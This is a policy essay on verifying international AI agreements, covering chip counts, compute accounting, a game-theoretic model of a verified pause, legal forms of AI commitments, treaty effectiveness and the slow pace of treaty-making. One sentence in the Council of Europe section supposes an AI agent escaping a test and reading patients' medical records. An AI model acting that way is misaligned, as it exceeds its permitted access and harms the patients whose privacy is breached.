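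| Testing an unreleased model | Access to the model, perhaps with its safeguards off | What the model can do and where it fails |

Counting chips probably reveals the least. Anyone with satellite images can already see many of the largest data centres, and inspectors can count chips without reading what is on them. Counting risks revealing more at military sites, where the location and layout may be secret.

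An audit of a training run can reveal how to build a better model. In principle, though, inspectors need only one fact, such as whether the run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. A trusted device could confirm that fact without showing them the code, much as the missile sensor could identify a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

Testing a rival's unreleased model would usually reveal more than other forms of inspection, because the test result is secret information. Hardware can keep the weights hidden from the testers, but if the model breaks into 48 of 60 test networks, they learn how good it is at cyberattacks. If they received only a "pass" or "fail", they would learn less, but they would still know which side of the threshold the model is on. An audit could do more lasting damage if it gave inspectors free access to a developer's code, since they could copy its methods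 for use in their own country.

Companies may resist inspection as strongly as armies do. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper recommends inspecting only the largest groups of chips and designing inspections to protect trade secrets.

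### What the proposals would check

Most published assessments of verification come from researchers who want governments to be able to limit AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews methods for locating chips, checking training runs and confirming that a test used the right model. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and ask where enforcement would fail first. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists ways to check limits on research. These are estimates based largely on published work and expert judgement, and none reports a trial between rival governments.

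| What to check | Main methods | How mature they are |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips at declared sites | Physical counts, seals and cameras | Usable now if inspectors can enter |
| Chip locations from a distance | Chips that signal roughly where they are | Need more secure hardware |
| New chips | Tracking from factory to data centre | Practical while few firms make the key parts |
| Undeclared data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, whistleblowers | Good for large sites, weak for small ones |
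| Training runs | Records of chip use, repeating part of the work, limits on links between chips | Mostly need years of development |
| Identity of a tested model | Secure hardware that matches the tested model to the one in use | Basic versions close, but perhaps not safe against a hostile state |
| Research | Interviews, resident auditors, reviews of code and plans | Some have precedents; others are untried |

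Inspectors could check training runs through *compute accounting*. A data centre's operator records what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and the operator shows that the unconfirmed chip time is too little for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 95% of that, 360,000 chip-hours remain. At 40% of the chips' top speed, this is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below a cap of 10²⁴. The unconfirmed time from two such months would together exceed the cap, so inspectors would need to confirm a larger share of the record or follow the site's work over time.

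Confirming the record without seeing secrets is difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but say such a site would be hard to establish. Another option, which would not require access to code, is to restrict the links between groups of chips so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. A third is to put a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip to confirm what the chip is doing without revealing the details. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of this processor in less than two years. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring known chips as unfinished.

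They consider undeclared data centres the weakest part of verification, because small or deliberately hidden sites are much harder to find than large ones. They cite Epoch AI, which had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but located facilities holding only 15% of them. Epoch AI had looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies can presumably find more.

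Restrictions on research are hard to verify because an idea can start in an experiment too small to attract attention. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea works at a larger scale takes more chips, so inspectors have a better chance of detecting it.

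Scher lists 28 measures, five of which he does not consider verification in the usual sense. Some have precedents. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and lets states request short-notice inspections of any site, although no state has yet requested one. The number of people able to advance frontier AI is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, so interviews and whistleblower programmes could cover many of them. These methods would help less if AI systems took over most of the research.

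### Gan's model of a verified pause

Even a verification method that works may have drawbacks that outweigh the benefits of an agreement. Gan (2026) modelled two rival countries that stop improving their AI but continue safety research in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan built the model to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040.

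One country is six months behind another. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which at first accounts for 81% of its progress. As the follower catches up, it has less left to learn from the leader, so it needs 12 months, not six, to reach a leader that has stopped. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has those 12 months to discover the breach and restart. This period is the leader's *response window*.

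Compute doubles every six months during the pause. In the model, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so a country's research capacity doubles every 12 months. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore begins from the same level of AI but can do its own research twice as fast. Learning from the leader does not speed up in the same way, so the follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months rather than six. The visible gap between the countries has not changed, but the leader has less time to respond.

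Each country then compares four outcomes. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 and control of advanced AI another 4, which the countries would share equally unless one of them broke away successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoff is 1.0 for each if both race, 3.2 for a country that secretly advances and succeeds, and 0.6 for a country that pauses while the other advances.

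If a country advances secretly and the other finds out in time, both go back to racing and get 1.0. With *p* as the chance of timely discovery, cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

so *p* must be at least about 32%. If monitoring produces discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month and the response window lasts *t* months, then p = 1 − e^(−mt). This means that *m* × *t* must be at least 0.383. When the window halves, monitoring must become twice as intensive.

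Monitoring that makes *m* discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m* points. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so the highest rate they will accept is 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, the window must last at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperation after that cost |
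|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last point at which both countries would choose to cooperate. By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would do better by racing than by paying for the monitoring.

Cooperation lasts longer if the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and inspectors verify that it does. Gan estimates that this would reduce the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the deal more valuable and moves the last workable date to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead moves that date to month 31.8. The game also stops applying then, because less time remains in its planned 36-month pause than a secret programme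 would need to catch up. Doubling the cost makes cooperation unworkable from the start.

#### How far to trust the dates

The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. If compute keeps growing and everything else stays the same, a secret programme can catch up faster and deterrence needs more monitoring. The dates depend on assumed payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from an AI Futures Project scenario, not from measurements of two countries.

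Several other assumptions matter:

- The leader can restart immediately. A delay of two months moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9.
- The follower has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader, however much compute grows. If that window also shrinks, the date can fall to month 12.4.
- Discoveries are always true and public, with no false alarms or disputes over evidence.
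- Overtaking the paused leader is enough to win. In Gan's simulation, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting.

The payoffs are also based on much lower risks than the simulation produces. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% with a completed 36-month pause. With those figures, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach, so its threat to restart is not credible.

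The real follower may also be stronger than the one in the model, whose own research runs as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. By Epoch AI's estimates, China has acquired about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. In Gan's results, the last workable date is month 8.0 for a follower with roughly 7% of the leader's compute and month 2.5 for one with roughly 18%. China would fall between those two cases if it used its compute as productively as the United States.

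Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets it exposes, which is the most serious omission for inspection. Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspectors as negligible and the loss of security as decisive. If inspections exposed secrets worth 0.3 points to each country, the countries could spend only 1.2 points on monitoring. The shortest workable window would then lengthen to about 8.6 months, and cooperation would end around month 12 instead of month 18.9.

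### Optimists and sceptics

Scher and Thiergart consider it "likely feasible" to verify many AI agreements, even if governments needed to do so very soon. Where technology is immature, they would use physical access instead. Scher and colleagues add that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. New production is easier to track because few companies make the parts and a single firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

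Sceptics reply that physical access is what a rival is most likely to refuse. Using an inspector in place of an unfinished device solves the engineering problem but makes the security problem worse. The optimists' estimates assume strong political will, but in Coe and Vaynman's cases, governments saw the benefits of a deal and still refused the inspections it required.

The two views also differ on how long monitoring chips will remain useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to block the same abilities. Their draft's limits on research would slow this trend, but they are harder to verify than limits on chips. A sceptic would therefore see the agreement as relying more and more on its weakest checks.

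An outside inspectorate could ease the trade-off by telling each side only whether the other was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and they have reason to be cautious, because the CIA reportedly used inspection teams in Iraq to gather intelligence for its own purposes. A government that suspected an AI inspectorate was being used the same way would keep it away from code and unreleased models.

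On this evidence, the sceptics have the stronger case on unreleased models and research, while the optimists have the stronger case on counting chips in large, declared data centres. Washington and Beijing could exchange such counts and let inspectors confirm them without examining any models. Each would learn roughly how much compute the other had at those sites, but not what it had trained there.

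## Binding treaties, declarations and technical guidance

If the United States and China agreed to exchange chip counts, they could sign a treaty, issue a joint declaration or leave the arrangement to their technical agencies. The wording might be the same in all three, but some forms would bind them more firmly than others.

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, compare international commitments on three dimensions:

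- *Obligation* is how far a commitment binds a state in law. A state that breaks a binding rule owes reparation to the states it injures, and a change of preference is no defence.
- *Precision* is how clearly a rule defines what a state must do. "Report every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days" is precise, while "promote the responsible use of compute" is not.
- *Delegation* is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it or settle disputes.

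These three dimensions can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and fairly precise, but it gives almost no authority to a third party. *Hard law* is high on all three dimensions, and *soft law* falls short on at least one. The boundary is blurred because a strong court can make up for vague wording. European judges did this with the competition rules in the Treaty of Rome, and Abbott and colleagues consider those rules almost as hard as fully precise law.

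Even a binding treaty can allow states to withdraw. Most arms control agreements let a state do so if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The three dimensions don't measure how strict a rule is or whether states obey it, so a declaration could contain a lower compute cap than a treaty.

### Six AI texts compared

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
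|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Low: a political statement | Low: no test or threshold | Low: no body oversees it |
| The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) | Low: advice to testers | Medium: detailed steps, but testers choose many settings | Low: nobody checks who follows it |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Low: companies volunteer | Medium: fixed questions, free answers | Low to medium: the OECD publishes the answers |
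| Council of Europe convention (2024) | High once in force, with wide exceptions | Low: general principles | Low: the parties review each other's reports |
| UN resolution creating the Global Dialogue (2025) | Low: no duties on how states treat AI | Low on AI, high on meeting arrangements | Low: a forum without power over its members |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High: law throughout the EU | Medium to high: an exact compute threshold, some vague duties | High: the Commission and EU courts |

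The Bletchley Declaration is the softest of the six, and the Network's guidance is close to a technical standard. Abbott and colleagues class technical standards as precise but non-binding, and note that states have reason to follow such rules as long as they expect others to. *Best Practice* fits that description only partly, because two testers can follow it and still get different scores for the same model.

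In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 adopted a code of conduct as part of its Hiroshima framework, with 11 actions for companies that develop advanced AI, including internal and independent testing. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire on how developers carry out the code, and that April it published the first answers, from 20 organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers describe their tests in their own words, and the OECD does not audit the descriptions.

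Publication still exposes developers to some outside scrutiny, since a journalist or a former employee can challenge a false answer. Abbott and colleagues' scale of delegation ranks public monitoring above confidential monitoring. The G7's attention has since partly moved to other issues. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, its 2026 commitments included protecting children who use AI, although leaders also discussed sharing information on incidents.

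The AI Act sets a precise threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its duty to evaluate models by "state of the art" methods is open to interpretation. This ambiguity matters less than it would in a treaty, because the Commission can issue guidance and EU courts can settle disputes. EU members had built those institutions decades earlier for other purposes. The United States and China have no shared regulator or court that could do the same for an agreement between them.

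### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention requires its parties to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks and, "where appropriate", require testing before a system's first use. Abbott and colleagues describe such conditional wording as a common way to soften a binding treaty.

The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026), but the convention was still not in force on 4 December. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not one of the Council's 46 members, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

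Governments have signed much more readily. Irish Tech News lists ten first signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* dates Canada's and Japan's signatures to 11 February 2025, the same day the United States declined to endorse the Paris declaration. Albania signed in June 2026. A state that signs but does not ratify must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties.

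Article 3 limits the convention in four ways:

- A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is outside it too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
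- For private companies, a state may apply the convention's main duties or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the latter when it signed in May 2025, as the Dutch Treaty Database shows.

An intelligence agency could therefore test a model's ability to break into foreign networks without applying the convention. A developer's tests of an unreleased model would often be exempt as research. If an agent escaped from one of those tests and read patients' medical records, the convention would probably apply, but only after the harm had begun.

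The parties will report their progress to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose. The convention gives no court the power to order a government to change its rules. Under Abbott and colleagues' classification, it belongs with the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which was binding but vague and gave little power to outside bodies.

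### What the first Global Dialogue produced

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus in resolution 79/325. Its purpose is to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The resolution schedules the Dialogue's meetings alongside an ITU summit in Geneva in 2026 and a UN science and technology forum in New York in 2027, according to a paragraph quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

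Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the Scientific Panel presented a preliminary report there, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The meeting led to a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw "emerging convergence" on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

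- AI can help development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build countries' capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to cooperate.

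The summary commits no government to anything. It describes computing power as something many countries lack and does not propose limiting it. The four points also include no common test for frontier models. The Dialogue meets again on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs.

### Does soft law harden?

Governments might accept such weak texts because they expect to strengthen them later. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, explain that states often prefer soft commitments even though hard law has advantages. The hopeful argument for starting softly has four premises:

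1. Governments accept a non-binding text sooner than a treaty, because it costs them less freedom of action and needs no ratification.
2. Officials and companies use the text and learn which rules work.
3. As they use it, they come to expect the same of others, so ignoring it becomes costly.
4. Governments then find it worthwhile to make the practice binding, and no state that they need refuses.

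Human rights standards began as a declaration and later became a binding treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was aspirational and had weak institutions behind it. Several countries wrote parts of it into their constitutions. In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is binding, more precise and overseen by a committee. The Covenant entered into force in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration.

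Negotiations on forests did not produce a binding treaty. At the 1992 Rio summit, governments could not agree on a forest convention and instead adopted a set of principles with "non-legally binding" in the title. After 15 more years of talks, they adopted another non-binding text in 2007. Many governments were willing to discuss forest management, but too few would accept binding duties on a resource inside their own borders. A government that regards its AI developers as a national asset might object to binding duties for the same reason.

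There is good evidence from AI that soft texts come sooner than binding ones. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a two-day summit, while the Council of Europe convention was still short of ratifications two years after it opened for signature. Governments have also used soft texts to learn, as the Network's members did in their joint tests. There is much less evidence that governments have come to face consequences for ignoring a soft text. The ministers who promised at Seoul to develop shared danger thresholds missed their deadline, and no government faced visible consequences.

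Domestic law has made some voluntary commitments binding. After companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish their own risk thresholds, California and New York passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. The promise may not have caused these laws, since legislators had other reasons to act, but it led companies to adopt a practice that the laws could build on.

A soft text can also delay a hard one, because a company can point to its voluntary commitments as a reason not to legislate. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether international rules tend to harden over time, but they note that exchange-rate rules softened when governments abandoned fixed rates.

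### More members or stronger duties

Negotiators often have to choose between a text that many states will join and one that requires its members to change more. Suppose 90 states would require developers to publish their own test results, 30 of those would also accept outside testing before release, and only five would let a regulator block a model. A text that all 90 would join could require only publication, while one that let regulators block models would have five members.

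The number of members is a poor measure of which text would have more effect, because so few countries are home to frontier developers. If the United States and China would accept publication but not outside testing, the weakest text would apply to most of those developers in their home countries. The 30 stricter states could still require outside testing, but only of models sold in their markets.

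Many more governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which imposed no duties, than endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing.

Larger groups may also produce weaker treaties in other fields. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have smaller effects. They suggest that negotiators weaken the terms to accommodate everyone. This evidence is only suggestive, because the choice of forum depends on the subject. States negotiate human rights treaties at the UN and many trade treaties in economic organisations, and human rights may be harder to improve by treaty.

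An agreement can start with a small group of states and add members later. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began with 23 countries in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has more than 160 members. Countries wanted to join because members gave each other better access to their markets. A group of states could make common AI tests attractive in the same way by accepting each other's results, which would save developers the cost of repeating tests.

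A compute cap is harder to start with a small group. States outside it could keep training models larger than the cap allows, so staying out would be more attractive than joining. The United States and China would probably both have to join at the start.

### High compliance with easy promises

States usually keep their treaties, even without penalties, and many scholars of international law find this encouraging. Abram and Antonia Chayes, leading members of what critics call the managerial school, argue that most breaches come from unclear wording, limited capacity or unexpected social and economic change. They think clearer rules, technical help and openness do more good than punishment.

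Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states choose which treaties to make, so high compliance may mean only that they promised little. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time but makes no more mistakes than before, because it now plays easier pieces.

The *depth* of a treaty is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country's largest training run would have used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap of 5 × 10²⁶ has no depth, a cap of 10²⁶ cuts the run by 75%, and a cap of 10²⁴ cuts it by 99.75%. The country could comply perfectly with all three, but complying with the highest cap would not show restraint.

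Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more profitable. Downs and colleagues model two states that each start with tariffs of 100%. The states can sustain a 5% cut if each responds to a breach by suspending cooperation for two periods. The deepest cut they can sustain this way is about 37%, which requires suspending cooperation forever after a breach.

The historical cases mostly fit the argument that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 largely froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, so neither side had to give up much. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. A country that lost a dispute under GATT could veto the ruling, but the new World Trade Organization would authorise retaliation unless every member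 objected.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more of its signatories than most arms agreements do, and they violated it many times. For example, it allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. Vague terms such as "naval base" explain some of the violations, but not the building of ships above a stated weight limit.

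The treaties that reduced missiles and conventional forces in Europe near the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they required deep cuts but had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues argue that the Soviet system was disappearing, so the cuts may have been less of a departure than they seem. This explanation is weak for the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which the two sides signed four years before the Soviet Union ended. But each side could have built new missiles if it caught the other cheating, and that threat is a kind of enforcement.

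For evaluation guidance, managerial remedies such as clearer instructions seem adequate so far. When South Korea's and Singapore's institutes got different scores for the same models, differences in their software were a more likely cause than cheating, and clearer instructions could narrow such gaps. For compute limits, the enforcement needed depends on depth, meaning how much a limit would change what states already plan to do. Governments could keep a cap above anyone's current plans without much enforcement, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would need penalties strong enough to outweigh the lead that a cheater could gain.

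### What 224 studies found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered the statistical research on what treaties achieve. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

| Field | Measurable effect in the intended direction? |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Yes, consistently |
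| Environment | No |
| Human rights | No |
| Humanitarian crises | No |
| Maritime matters | No |
| Security | No |

In a comparison of treaties outside trade and finance, only those with enforcement procedures, such as financial penalties or expulsion, tended to work better. The comparison also covered procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency.

Some results were the opposite of what governments intended. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, and GATT, a trade agreement, to a decrease in trade. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

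These findings don't prove that treaties caused the differences. States that sign a treaty differ from those that don't, and *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* discusses why it is hard to isolate the effect of signing in observational studies. Some fields may show no measurable effect because there are too few good studies to detect one. And negotiators may include enforcement mainly in treaties that states already intend to keep.

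The review covered treaties, not guidance like the Network's, but its results on timing are relevant. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found much smaller effects from ratification than from signing, and none from entry into force. He takes this as a sign that treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal. If so, regular meetings of government testers could change practice even without binding rules. This evidence is indirect, since signing a treaty is more public than attending a technical meeting.

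For compute limits, the results suggest that inspections would achieve little without an agreed response to violations. But the review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the American–Soviet arms treaties, the closest precedent for a compute cap between the United States and China. Those treaties were binding and precise but gave little authority to a third party, so each side had to respond to violations itself.

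The obvious penalty for breaking a compute cap is to cut off the offender's supply of advanced chips. That would hurt a country that buys American-designed chips much more than it would hurt the United States. To deter the United States, other members would need leverage, such as Taiwan's chip factories, Dutch chip-making machines or Chinese rare earths, and their governments would have to be willing to use it.

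## Whether treaty-making is too slow for AI

Even a treaty with strong penalties would achieve little if its terms were out of date by the time it took effect. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the *pacing problem*, "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, ASU News, 2018).

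According to Marchant's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), this gap leaves some problems governed by obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. AI has examples of both. The EU's compute threshold no longer picks out only the most advanced models, and no legal threshold counts the compute a model uses after training.

Even if diplomats worked quickly, they would still face *Collingridge's dilemma*. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can control a young technology fairly easily, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and firms depend on it that control is slow and expensive. In 2019, for example, few businesses relied on language models, so governments could have restricted the publication of model weights without much resistance, but they had little idea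 which abilities to worry about.

Faster negotiation would ease the pacing problem but could worsen Collingridge's dilemma, because negotiators would know less about the technology when they chose the terms. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* warns that premature rules may regulate too much or too little, or cover a technology that soon fizzles out.

The argument that treaties are too slow for AI has four premises:

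1. AI changes greatly within months.
2. Treaties take years to negotiate and bring into force.
3. A treaty's terms depend on technical details that change along with AI.
4. States cannot change those terms cheaply afterwards.

If all four premises are true, an AI treaty will be out of date for most of the time it is in force. How hard a treaty is to change depends on the amendment procedure that states write into it, which is a separate subject. The other premises can be checked against measurements of AI progress, the dates of past treaties and the wording of particular terms.

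### How quickly AI changes

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time from UK AISI and Anthropic are about four months, though UK AISI's uses an 80% success rate.

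At four months per doubling, the horizon doubles six times in two years and becomes 64 times longer. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when negotiators first met, the best model two years later could do tasks that take a person eight working days. The result depends heavily on the rate, since the horizon would grow about 11-fold in two years if it doubled every seven months and almost 300-fold if it doubled every 89 days.

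In May 2026 METR estimated one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but said its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The tests therefore cannot confirm that the trend has continued. They are also mostly software tasks, and progress on other kinds of tasks may be slower.

AI has improved at a similar speed in mathematics. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier *saturated*, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart.

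The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

AI capabilities change within months, at least in software and mathematics. Other facts that matter to a treaty change more slowly, such as who makes the most advanced chips and which countries have the most frontier developers.

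### How long treaties take

*Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) compares ten arms control treaties. Nine took roughly one to three years from official proposal to final text, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took about eight. Trade talks take about as long, averaging 28 months across 88 regional agreements, according to VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly because many states had joined and obeyed them, so the sample leaves out long talks that produced no treaty.

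States then have to ratify the text. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists about 20 treaties on subjects other than intellectual property, and half of them entered into force within two years of signing. This figure is also biased towards successful treaties, since a treaty that never enters into force has no waiting time to count.

| Treaty | Negotiations | Text adopted | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
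|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 or 1984 to 1992 | 3 September 1992 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 to August 1996 | 10 September 1996 | 24 September 1996 | Not in force |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 to September 1987 | 16 September 1987 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 |

Sources differ on how long the chemical weapons talks took. *Chemical Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives 12 years. Bennett counts from 1984, when a working group set up in 1980 received the task of working out a ban (OPCW 2020). A former British official writing for Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 2022) counts some twenty years of discussion and negotiation after the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

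Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in under three years, but it can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and 30 years later it is still not in force. Yet a treaty can influence states before it binds them, and this one has had some effect. Bennett notes that only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and that much of the treaty's monitoring network is already running.

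The Montreal Protocol's condition for entering into force was easier to meet. It needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the text at the NUS Centre for International Law. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states with two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States, so such a treaty could enter into force without China but not without the United States.

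Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. If the pattern holds for AI, a UN body that proposed a treaty on dangerous models might slow the talks by presenting it as a security matter.

Limiting how long a treaty lasts may help more. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a time limit took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. This fits Fearon's argument that states hold out longer over terms they expect to last. A compute treaty that expired after three years might therefore be quicker to negotiate, and it would lapse before its numbers were far out of date. But states may put time limits on agreements that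 were already easier to reach, so adding one might not halve the delay.

The Council of Europe's AI convention fits the general pattern. Negotiations took roughly two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), and the convention was still not in force 27 months after it opened for signature. It is reasonable to expect an ordinary treaty to take four years from first meeting to binding law, but one could take less, because the delay depends partly on how much the text demands and whose consent it needs.

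### The talks on autonomous weapons

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. A UN human rights rapporteur raised the subject in 2013. The next year, governments took it up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Renata Dwan said on *Global Dispatches*. That treaty dates from 1980 and has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

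By November 2026 a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted formal negotiations to begin that year. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting them at a review conference in Geneva. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked the conference to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol.

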